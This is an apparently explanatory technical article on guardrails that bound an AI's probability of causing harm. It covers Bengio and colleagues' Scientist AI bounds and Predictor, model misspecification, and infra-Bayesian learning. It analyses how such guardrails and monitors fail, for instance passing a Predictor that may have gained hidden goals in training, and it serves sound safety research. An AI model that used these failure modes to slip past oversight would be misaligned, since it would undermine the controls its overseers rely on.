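Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulated world where they could calculate posteriors exactly. The world is a ten-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a random reward. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and the actual reward varies around this mean with a variance of 1.

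Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory. The agent begins with equal priors and updates them after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the mean reward of the best arm in an average episode, so the arms with the highest mean rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

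The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocked an arm if its estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold:

- One used the harm probability under the cautious theory from the independent-data result, even though the agent's choices made the data dependent.
- One used the highest harm probability in the plausible set.
- One used the posterior predictive probability.
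- One cheated by using the true probability.

The episode ended if a guardrail blocked every arm. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, there were almost no explosions with the cheating guardrail at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. These happened because risk accumulated over the steps, not because the guardrail's estimates were wrong. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times in a row has about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk over the whole episode to 10 per cent would require a risk of at most about 0.4 per cent per step.

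The posterior predictive guardrail also had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds, generally with lower rewards than the cheating guardrail. The plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, which led to few explosions and little reward, and rarely rejected any when α was close to 1. Rewards rose at first as α increased, but at a threshold of 0.1 early explosions eventually began to reduce them. At middling values of α, this guardrail performed slightly better or slightly worse than the posterior predictive one. The guardrail built for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

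These results do not show that the worst-case search gave a better balance of safety and reward than a simple average. They also provide little evidence about the theorem at the values of α where the guardrail was most useful. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 0.05 would require an α below about 0.00005. The theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues also let an agent choose arms uniformly for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking or explosions, and checked how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, the bound was valid much more often than the theorem required. But when α was large, the valid bounds came mostly from safer arms, and the bound was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. One likely reason is that an arm with a harm probability of 0.5 has a mean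 reward equal to the limit, which few arms reach, so most mistaken theories about such an arm underestimate its reward and hence its danger.

### An average in place of a worst case

Bengio also explained the theorems in plain language in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He argued that more computing power could make an AI system safer, because neural networks could approximate the exact posterior more closely without more data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* then proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, with a rule for nearly impossible scenarios. A probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so the guardrail should reject any request that depends on such an event.

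*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design so far. It does not cite the earlier harm-bound paper, and its guardrail relies on a neural network, the Predictor, instead of searching for a worst-case theory. The Predictor learns to estimate the probabilities that an exact Bayesian posterior would give to statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that a question about harm is about the world rather than what people would say about it. The theories in the posterior are causal models, and the Predictor's target is the average over all of them.

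The guardrail compares two of the Predictor's estimates, the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and the probability of harm if it withholds the answer. It converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and takes the difference:

excess = log-odds(harm | release) − log-odds(harm | withhold)

A negative difference counts as zero. If the difference reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same rule can apply to actions if there is a safe default.

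Suppose the three theories all assign harm a probability of 0.001 if the system does nothing. Releasing the answer raises the posterior predictive to 0.0038, so the odds of harm nearly quadruple and the excess is about 1.34. A rise from 0.5 to 0.79 would give the same excess. The guardrail therefore responds to small absolute increases in rare harms and does not count harm that would have happened anyway.

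Dalrymple's specification can reject an AI that makes a patient safer overall if the AI also causes harm that inaction would have avoided. The log-odds guardrail allows the action in such a case because it compares only the two overall probabilities of harm and finds no excess. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need separate analysis.

Averaging can make a large difference when a dangerous theory has little weight, because the theory then affects the average but cannot block an action by itself. If C is true, releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.2, an excess of about 5.5. Averaging gives an excess of only 1.34, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would release the answer. A worst-case search with δ at 0.02 would include C and block the answer.

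Under the 2026 definitions, a Predictor that reports 0.0038 in this situation has made no error, even though the true probability is 0.2, because Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the exact posterior rather than the process that generates harm. They treat it as a separate question whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. The 2024 theorem addressed this gap between posterior and truth, but assumed that the exact posterior was available. The 2026 paper focuses on whether a trained network will closely approximate the posterior and whether it might acquire hidden goals during training.

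### Accuracy relative to the posterior

The accuracy argument assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor's estimates converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions it will be given in use. Bengio and colleagues deduce that confident mistakes become rare. For instance, the share of questions shrinks towards zero for which the Predictor gives a probability below 0.005 while the posterior gives more than 0.01. This follows because any such mistake requires an error of more than 0.005, and the assumption already makes errors of that size rare.

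A guardrail can use a safety margin to allow for the Predictor's remaining error. If the Predictor is usually within 0.002 of the posterior, then when its estimate is below 0.008, the posterior is probably below 0.01. The paper also argues that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will correctly classify statements that the data show to be true or false. The paper's overall claim of accuracy also depends on the Predictor interpreting each question as people intended, which the paper supports with informal arguments.

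Convergence for nearly all questions is weaker than the 2024 guarantee, which covers every action. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor may remain overconfident on rare questions, and these could include questions about unusual and dangerous actions. Small errors in probability can also become large errors in log-odds. If the posterior puts the probability of harm at 0.0005 after release and 0.00001 otherwise, the excess in log-odds is about 3.9. A Predictor that gave 0.00001 in both cases would be wrong by less than 0.0005 but would show no excess. Protecting against rare catastrophes therefore requires errors much smaller than the probabilities of the catastrophes.

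### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main theorem concerns Predictors that are still imperfect. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, as judged by the exact posterior. They sort possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. The theorem states that

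P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million.

The proof is simple, but it is difficult to show that C and R are both small. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, which removes one reason for C to be large. To argue that R is small, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10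 to the power of −20,000.

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. That assumption would be badly wrong if one defect could cause all the mistakes. For example, a Predictor that failed to register whether an answer had been released would give the same probability of harm either way. The excess would then be zero for every message, and the guardrail would never act. Training is supposed to include questions about the effects of releasing answers, which would penalise this defect, but the example shows why we can infer little about how rare the pattern is from the number of mistakes.

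Researchers cannot compute C or R directly in practice. They could search a band for dangerous Predictors and might find enough to refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find enough would not prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the bound would need a further assumption, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time while the safety limit applies to the whole deployment. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total increase of 10 would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that the posterior's own guardrail keeps the total within the limit. They suggest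 dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the rules for doing so to future work.

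## What goes wrong when no hypothesis is true?

The harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues proved assume that the true theory is on the list of theories and has a prior above zero. This assumption is called realizability, and a list that violates it is misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, counts a model as correctly specified only if one of its members is exactly the process that generated the data, which almost never happens in practice.

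A theory of the whole world is especially hard to get exactly right, because the computer that has to use it is part of that world. It might be possible to write the theory down, since a few physical laws might generate all of history, much as a short program can generate endless digits of pi. But computing their predictions would mean simulating the world in complete detail, including the computer running the simulation, and no computer is big enough for that. People therefore use theories that leave most things out. A model of a power grid, for example, might treat a million customers as a single random quantity. Such omissions make a theory's probabilities slightly wrong, so the theory is not exactly true.

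If the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses, its posterior probability is zero from the start, and the theorem behind the plausible-set bound gives no protection. More data will not fix this. Jewson notes that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not fade.

### Where the posterior goes instead

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what the posterior does in this situation. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of theories. For independent observations, these are the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which statisticians also call Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives Berk's result in this form. The relative entropy of a theory is

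D(truth ‖ theory) = Σ P(x | truth) × ln [P(x | truth) / P(x | theory)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. It is the average amount per observation by which the theory's log-likelihood falls short of the truth's. It is zero only if the theory's probabilities match the true ones, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

The posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth because small differences in fit add up. If one theory is closer to the truth than another by 0.01 nats, its lead in log-likelihood grows by 0.01 nats per observation on average and eventually becomes overwhelming.

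If two theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge on either. Suppose a coin is fair and the only theories give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. The log-odds between them drift at random, and after 10,000 tosses they typically favor one theory by about 40 nats. The posterior then puts almost all its probability on that false theory, and it may later put almost all of it on the other. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

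Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to a list of theories that omits the true one, by replacing the true theory with the closest theories on the list. They do not extend the harm bound in the same way. If a single theory is closest, their argument would show only that the bound is eventually at least as high as the probability of harm under that theory, which may be far below the true probability.

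### A bound that is five times too low

Suppose an action truly causes harm 5 per cent of the time and there are only two theories. The low theory gives harm a probability of 1 per cent and the high theory gives it 30 per cent. Their relative entropies are

- low theory: 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041 nats
- high theory: 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) ≈ 0.201 nats

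The low theory therefore gains about 0.159 nats on the high theory with each observation. After 100 observations, the expected log-odds are about 15.9 nats, or odds of about 8 million to one.

If a designer wrongly believes that one of the theories is true and gives them equal priors, the plausible-set rule requires α below 0.025 for a failure probability δ of 0.05. With α at 0.024, the high theory typically drops out of the plausible set after about 24 observations. The worst-case search then covers only the low theory and gives a harm bound of 0.01, a fifth of what it should be. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 would allow the action. Averaging does no better, since the posterior predictive is also about 0.01 by the hundredth observation.

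This error has little to do with bad luck in the sample. The high theory would be favoured after 100 observations only if harm occurred in at least ten of them, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. The same error occurs for any true harm rate between 1 and about 9.2 per cent, so the bound can be up to nine times too low.

### Why accurate prediction does not secure caution

Relative entropy penalises a theory for being wrong in either direction. In the example, the high theory overestimates harm and loses to a theory that underestimates it, although only an underestimate can make a guardrail allow something dangerous.

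Relative entropy also depends on how well a theory predicts all the data, most of which may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose each observation includes a routine sensor reading, which is equally likely to be high or low, and a record of whether harm occurred, which has a true probability of one in a thousand. One theory is right about the sensor but puts the probability of harm at one in a million. A second is right about harm but gives a high reading a probability of 0.56. The first has the lower relative entropy, about 0.0059 nats compared with 0.0073, so with enough data the posterior concentrates on it even though it underestimates the probability of harm by a factor of a thousand.

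Which theory is closest can also depend on the situations in which people collect the data. Suppose a robot causes harm in 1 per cent of slow movements and 30 per cent of fast ones, but the low and high theories both ignore speed. If the data contain only slow movements, the low theory fits perfectly, and the guardrail applies its 1 per cent estimate to fast movements too. The high theory is closer only if more than about 28 per cent of the movements in the data are fast. A true theory would give the correct probability of harm at both speeds, whatever the mix.

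This matters for an AI agent because its choices determine much of its data. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Berk's conclusion still holds if the learner's mix of actions converges, but this result does not establish whether the mix will converge.

### What a credal set changes

If the true probability of harm is 5 per cent and a credal set contains every probability from 1 to 30 per cent, the set's upper probability of 30 per cent is a valid harm bound, although it is six times the true probability. The bound is valid as long as some member of the set gives harm at least its true probability, so the set doesn't need to include the true probability itself.

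This assumption is much weaker than realizability, but it can still be false. If the true probability is 5 per cent, a credal set from 0.5 to 2 per cent gives an upper probability that is too low by a factor of 2.5. A certificate for that set could still pass every check. The designers could guard against this by widening the set, but that would loosen the bound.

Learning from data can also bring the original problem back. Suppose each prior in the designers' set gives both the low and high theories a weight of at least 0.1, and the designers update every prior with Bayes' rule. After the 100 observations, even the prior that most favoured the high theory gives it a posterior of about one in a million, and the upper probability of harm falls to just above 0.01. The likelihood cut-off that Löhr and colleagues use would also discard the high theory. The wide set stays valid only if nobody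 narrows it by comparing false theories with each other. Infra-Bayesianism is designed to avoid this problem by learning with hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### When the posterior misses even the closest theory

Berk's result depends on conditions that can fail. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumptions are not enough.

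Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail at an ordinary statistical task, fitting a curve to points. In their simplest experiment, the true curve is a flat line at zero. A coin toss determines whether each point is exactly at the origin or at a random horizontal position with some vertical noise. The models are polynomials of increasing complexity, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line is one of these models, has a substantial prior and is the closest to the truth in relative entropy. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex curves, which predicted badly.

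The points at the origin cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the right line. An average over many complex curves can match noise that varies from place to place, which no single curve on the list can do. The average therefore has a better log-likelihood than the flat line, so Bayes' rule gives more weight to the complex curves that make it up.

In a version with one large model of fixed size, the posterior eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to learn whether the same thing happens with real data. Their result undermines the hope that a misspecified posterior will at least concentrate on the best available theory.

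### Tempered and generalised posteriors

Their remedy is to make the posterior respond less strongly to the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)^η

Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm sets η from the data. In one polynomial experiment, it set η to about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it predicted almost as well as ordinary Bayes.

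In the example with the low and high theories, setting η to 0.1 makes the odds favoring the low theory after 100 observations about 5 to one, instead of 8 million to one. The high theory stays in the plausible set, and the bound is a valid 0.30. But after 1,000 observations the odds are back to 8 million to one, so tempering only delays the mistake. SafeBayes would probably not even delay it, because it picks a small η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior quickly concentrates on the wrong theory.

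McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved a more general version of this point in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024). When the posterior concentrates, the learning rate barely affects predictions in moderate or large samples. They conclude that tempering alone cannot correct the miscalibration that misspecification causes.

If the learning rate instead kept falling roughly in proportion to one over the sample size, the odds between the low and high theories would stay at about the same level forever. The high theory would then stay in the plausible set, but the guardrail would also stop learning from evidence of this kind. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reports learning rates that fell this way in a regression that left out an important variable. The rates were tuned with some versions of cross-validation, which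 tests predictions on data held back from the fit.

Choosing the learning rate remains difficult. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one proposed method, comparing the data with the posterior's predictions, cannot distinguish between learning rates in a standard linear model. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a formula that tends to produce wider posteriors and so reduces overconfidence. The extra width reflects uncertainty about which theory is closest to the truth, but a harm bound must also allow for how far that theory is from the truth.

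Generalised posteriors replace the log-likelihood with another measure of how badly a theory fits, which can change the theory the posterior concentrates on. If the designers count every harmful observation twice, for example, the posterior eventually concentrates on the theory with the high harm rate, and the bound is valid. But if the list contained every possible harm rate, the same weighting would lead the posterior to concentrate on a rate of about 9.5 per cent, nearly double the true rate.

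Other measures limit the effect of outliers. Under Bayes' rule, one faulty sensor reading can almost eliminate a theory that gave the reading a very low probability, even if the theory predicts harm accurately. Jewson warns that the scale of a new measure needs calibration, because multiplying the measure by a constant changes how concentrated the posterior is. The resulting weights are also no longer probabilities that the theories are true, so the 2024 theorem does not apply to them.

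### Broad priors, catch-alls and model checks

Many Bayesians would object that nobody should begin with only two theories. Suppose the designers reserve 1 per cent of the prior for a broader theory in which harm has a constant but unknown rate, with every rate initially equally likely. If harm occurs in 5 of the first 100 observations and 10 of the first 200, the broader theory's posterior rises to about 6 per cent and then about 75 per cent. After the first 100, the broader theory gives harm a probability of about 0.059. The plausible set with α at 0.024 now includes this theory, and the bound is valid and fairly tight.

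The broader theory still assumes a constant rate. Suppose the true rate is 2 per cent on calm days and 32 per cent on stormy days, and one day in ten is stormy. The posterior then concentrates near the average of 5 per cent, which is less than a sixth of the true rate on stormy days. A designer who thought of storms could add them to the model, but some other omission would remain. Jewson accepts that flexible models reduce the problem, but adds that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

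A catch-all hypothesis is only the claim that none of the listed theories is true, and it is meant to cover whatever the designers did not think of. Bayes' rule cannot update it in the usual way, because it assigns no particular probability to the data. It assigns no particular probability to harm either, so the designers have to supply both its weight and its harm probability.

The cautious choice is to assume harm is certain under the catch-all. If the catch-all has a fixed weight ε and the low theory has the rest, the average probability of harm is 0.01 × (1 − ε) + ε. This gives a valid bound of about 0.06 when ε is 0.05, but an invalid one of about 0.02 when ε is 0.01. In a worst-case search, a catch-all that entered the plausible set would raise the bound to 1 for every action, making the bound useless.

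The averaged version is equivalent to using a particular credal set. Statisticians test how sensitive a model is by mixing it with a share ε of any other distribution, which they call ε-contamination. The upper probability of harm across all such mixtures is exactly the average above. A Bayesian who adds a cautious catch-all and a designer who widens a credal set this way therefore both have to choose how large ε should be.

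Model checking is a way to detect a bad list of theories rather than allow for one in advance. Under the low theory, the probability of five or more harms in 100 observations is only about one in 300, so a simple check would flag such a count even though the posterior puts almost all its weight on the low theory. The designers could then look for a better theory. But a check of the total number of harms would not reveal the effect of storms, because the average rate is right.

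Checks are weakest for rare catastrophes. If the true probability of a catastrophe is one in ten thousand per observation and the favoured theory puts it at one in a million, 1,000 observations have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no catastrophe, which is also what the theory predicts.

### How Scientist AI's developers defend the assumption

In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues require that at least one of the causal models they consider is correct. They argue that this is reasonable because models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They infer that this language could express every known scientific model from the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

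This is a good reason to think the list is broad, but known scientific models are themselves approximations. Even if some program describes the world exactly, it may be far too long or slow for a trained network to take into account. The network would then in effect work with a smaller list, which may not contain the truth.

Bengio and colleagues also address the problem that the Predictor is part of the world it predicts. Their causal models treat each released answer as set from outside, so a model can describe the consequences of an answer without simulating how the Predictor produced it. This removes one source of circularity, but they leave some of the formal details to later work.

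A further requirement is that every cause at work in the future has already operated in the past. They compare this to the laws of physics staying the same. The requirement is harder to defend for models of people and institutions, since a new technology may lead people to behave in ways that no earlier data reveal.

Scientist AI's proponents acknowledge that the exact posterior can be wrong if the theories are misspecified. They define danger relative to that posterior, so a Predictor could pass as safe because the posterior underestimates the harm.

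In the earlier harm-bound paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether a bound could rely on partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong before they make a dangerous decision. If it could, the assumption could be relaxed, because the prior would not need to give weight to any single theory that is right about everything.

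## What does infra-Bayesianism add to credal sets?

Applying Bayes' rule to each member of a credal set can bring back the overconfidence of a single posterior. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed and Dalrymple drew on, keeps the sets but changes how an agent learns with them. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the theory is meant for learning without realizability.

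### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Unlike a Bayesian theory, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities open. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, and the program can learn it by counting cars. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights, so the hypothesis leaves the split open. For each setting of the lights, it gives a credal set containing every distribution of traffic with that expected total.

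*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a hypothesis true if the real distribution of outcomes is inside the hypothesis's credal set in every round. The distribution may change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done so far. Several hypotheses can be true at once, for example a vague one and a precise one.

This condition is much easier to meet than realizability. In the earlier example, harm occurs at a rate of 2 per cent on calm days and 32 per cent on stormy ones, so every theory with a constant rate is false. But the hypothesis that the rate is always between 1 and 35 per cent is true, and someone could propose it without knowing that storms affect the rate.

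The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value, meaning the policy's lowest expected value under any distribution in the hypothesis. In effect, an adversary settles whatever the hypothesis leaves open, but it can choose only among distributions, not outcomes. If a policy fails one time in a thousand under every distribution in the set, the agent therefore treats failure as a one-in-a-thousand risk.

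### How updating can reverse a plan

Suppose a controller runs a town's water pump. The pump is either worn or leaking, and the controller has no grounds for assigning probabilities to the two possibilities. A warning light comes on with probability 0.5 if the pump is worn and 0.2 if it is leaking.

If the light stays off, the pump runs as usual, delivering 20 per cent of the town's water needs if it is worn and 50 per cent if it is leaking. If the light comes on, the controller can run the pump slowly, which delivers 80 per cent if the pump is worn but only 10 per cent if it is leaking. Alternatively, it can switch to a backup pump, which delivers 40 per cent either way.

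At the start of the day, the two plans have these expected values:

| Plan if the light comes on | Pump is worn | Pump is leaking | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run slowly | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Use the backup | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 0.30 |

The worst case is always one of the two possibilities, not a mixture of them, so the best plan is to run the pump slowly if the light comes on.

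When the light comes on, the controller applies Bayes' rule to each member of the credal set. Both possibilities remain, still without weights. Running slowly might now deliver only 10 per cent, while the backup guarantees 40 per cent, so the controller switches to the backup. It has abandoned its plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. At the start of the day, a controller that always behaves like this guarantees an expected value of only 0.30, when 0.42 was available.

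The update discarded two relevant facts. The light was two and a half times as likely to come on if the pump was worn. If the pump was leaking, nearly all the day's expected water came from the case where the light stayed off, so a poor result after it came on would lower that expectation only slightly.

An agent with a single probability distribution can ignore the branch that did not occur, because that branch contributes the same amount whatever the agent does next. With several distributions, the contribution differs between them, and this can change which distribution is the worst case.

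### Scale and offset

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both facts by attaching two numbers to each probability distribution. The result is an affine measure, which consists of a scale λ, a probability distribution μ and an offset b. If f is the value of each possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, the affine measure assigns it

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, each of which multiplies a policy's expected value under a probability distribution by a scale and adds an offset. The policy's value is the lowest result across the set. The set must be closed, convex and normalized so that a policy certain to earn 0 has value 0 and a policy certain to earn 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory series, uses credal sets to keep the mathematics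 simple, but updating a credal set in the infra-Bayesian way generally produces other scales and offsets.

The update has three steps, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out for problems with finitely many outcomes. When the warning light comes on, they work as follows:

1. Multiply each scale by the probability of the observation. The scale becomes 0.5 for the worn pump and 0.2 for the leaking one.
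2. Add to each offset the expected value from the branch that did not occur. The offset becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the worn pump and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the leaking one.
3. Rescale. Here this means subtracting 0.10 from both offsets and then dividing all the scales and offsets by 0.5.

| | Scale | Offset | Run slowly | Use the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump is worn | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
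| Pump is leaking | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.76 |
| Worst case | | | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Running slowly is still the better choice. Before the third step, the worst cases were 0.42 and 0.30, the same as at the start of the day, and rescaling does not change their order. The update therefore never gives the agent a reason to abandon its original plan.

Beliefs now depend on goals. The offset records how much value the agent expected in the other branch, so two agents with the same evidence but different aims have different infradistributions. The scores are also no longer forecasts. Now that the light is on, the expected share of water from running slowly is 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.1 if it is leaking, but the score for running slowly is 0.64.

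The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy thinks the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it combines imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

### Weighted mixtures and Knightian unions

An infra-Bayesian agent can also weight its hypotheses when there are grounds for doing so. Suppose an action's worst-case expected value is 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another. In a weighted mixture, the adversary picks one member from each hypothesis, and the agent averages the two. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the action's worst-case value is 0.55. In a Knightian union, the agent pools the members of both hypotheses into one set without weights. The adversary can pick any of them, so the worst-case value is 0.1.

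Updating a weighted mixture resembles Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to a generalised probability of the observation, which is the divisor in the third step above. This probability measures how much the agent's remaining choices can matter under the hypothesis. If they cannot matter, the probability is zero and the hypothesis drops out of the mixture.

Suppose an agent considers it possible that a meteor will destroy everything, making all actions worthless. A mixture that gives this hypothesis a weight of 5 per cent lowers every action's score by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. In a union, every action scores 0, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

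### Regret and learnability

To learn well, an agent should eventually do almost as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Regret measures the shortfall. For N rounds, Kosoy defines it as

regret = N × (best guaranteed value per round) − (worst-case expected total reward)

The best guaranteed value is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal set for each action but not which distribution the adversary would choose from it. If this value is 0.6 and the agent's expected total over 1,000 rounds could be as low as 570, the regret is 600 − 570 = 30.

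Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps regret over N rounds below a constant times Nᵖ for every hypothesis in the class, where p is less than 1. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. Research on adversarial problems often compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose a more modest standard because, in some problems with many steps, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

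Kosoy's algorithm for bandits, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the most optimistic one, whose best action has the highest guaranteed expected reward, and repeats that action. If the hypothesis is true, the expected reward is at least that high. If the rewards fall short, the average outcome eventually rules out the hypothesis, possibly along with others, and the algorithm discards them.

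Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with N, the regret of IUCB is at most proportional to

R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N / S

Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. R measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. S depends on the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the space of possible outcomes, and the bound becomes useless as S approaches zero. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, so that number can be infinite.

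If false hypotheses can be clearly distinguished from the truth whenever acting on them would substantially reduce reward, regret grows only as a power of log N.

The theorem requires linear equations to define each credal set, as in the traffic example, where the expected number of trips equals a fixed total. The hypotheses must also depend linearly on finitely many unknown parameters, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too sharply. Requiring equations excludes many hypotheses that would be useful for a harm bound, such as "the probability of harm is at most 2 per cent" and the hypothesis about storms, because they are inequalities. Kosoy warns that simple bandits in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

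### Learning from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy drop the requirement for linear equations and separate forecasting from choosing. Their forecasting method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor, which bets against the market's forecast when the forecast lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts stayed far outside a true hypothesis's credal set, its bettor would profit steadily until it owned more than the total, which is impossible, so the forecasts must come close to the credal set of every true hypothesis.

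In each round, the squared distance between the forecast and a true hypothesis's credal set is between 0 and 1. With K hypotheses, the sum of these squared distances over all rounds is at most ln(2K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 10.6, however many rounds there are.

A forecast can be inside a true credal set and still be too optimistic. If the true rate of harm is 5 per cent, a credal set of rates between 1 and 30 per cent is true, but it also contains a forecast of 1 per cent. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward.

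The algorithm then chooses actions at random, with probabilities that keep regret low under any hypothesis close to the current forecast. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret is unavoidable when an agent cannot yet tell such hypotheses apart. If this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the permitted forecasting error, and the forecasts are good enough, the class is learnable. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power.

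For Kosoy's linear bandits, this approach makes regret proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square, a tenfold improvement for ten dimensions. Appel and Kosoy also study multi-step tasks, in which the agent moves between S states using A possible actions. Over T episodes of H steps each, their regret bound grows roughly as H√(S³AT), while the previous best bound grew as T to the power of 2/3. For a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 in the new bound and 10,000 in the previous one.

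The result for multi-step tasks allows inequalities, but the regret bound now increases with the number of states and actions. Appel and Kosoy note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, so these bounds describe how much data an agent needs rather than what is practical to compute.

### A small implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the affine measures that can determine a worst case, much as one can describe a polygon by its corners. At each step, the agent picks the candidate policy with the highest worst-case expected value, acts and updates. Given a single affine measure containing an ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

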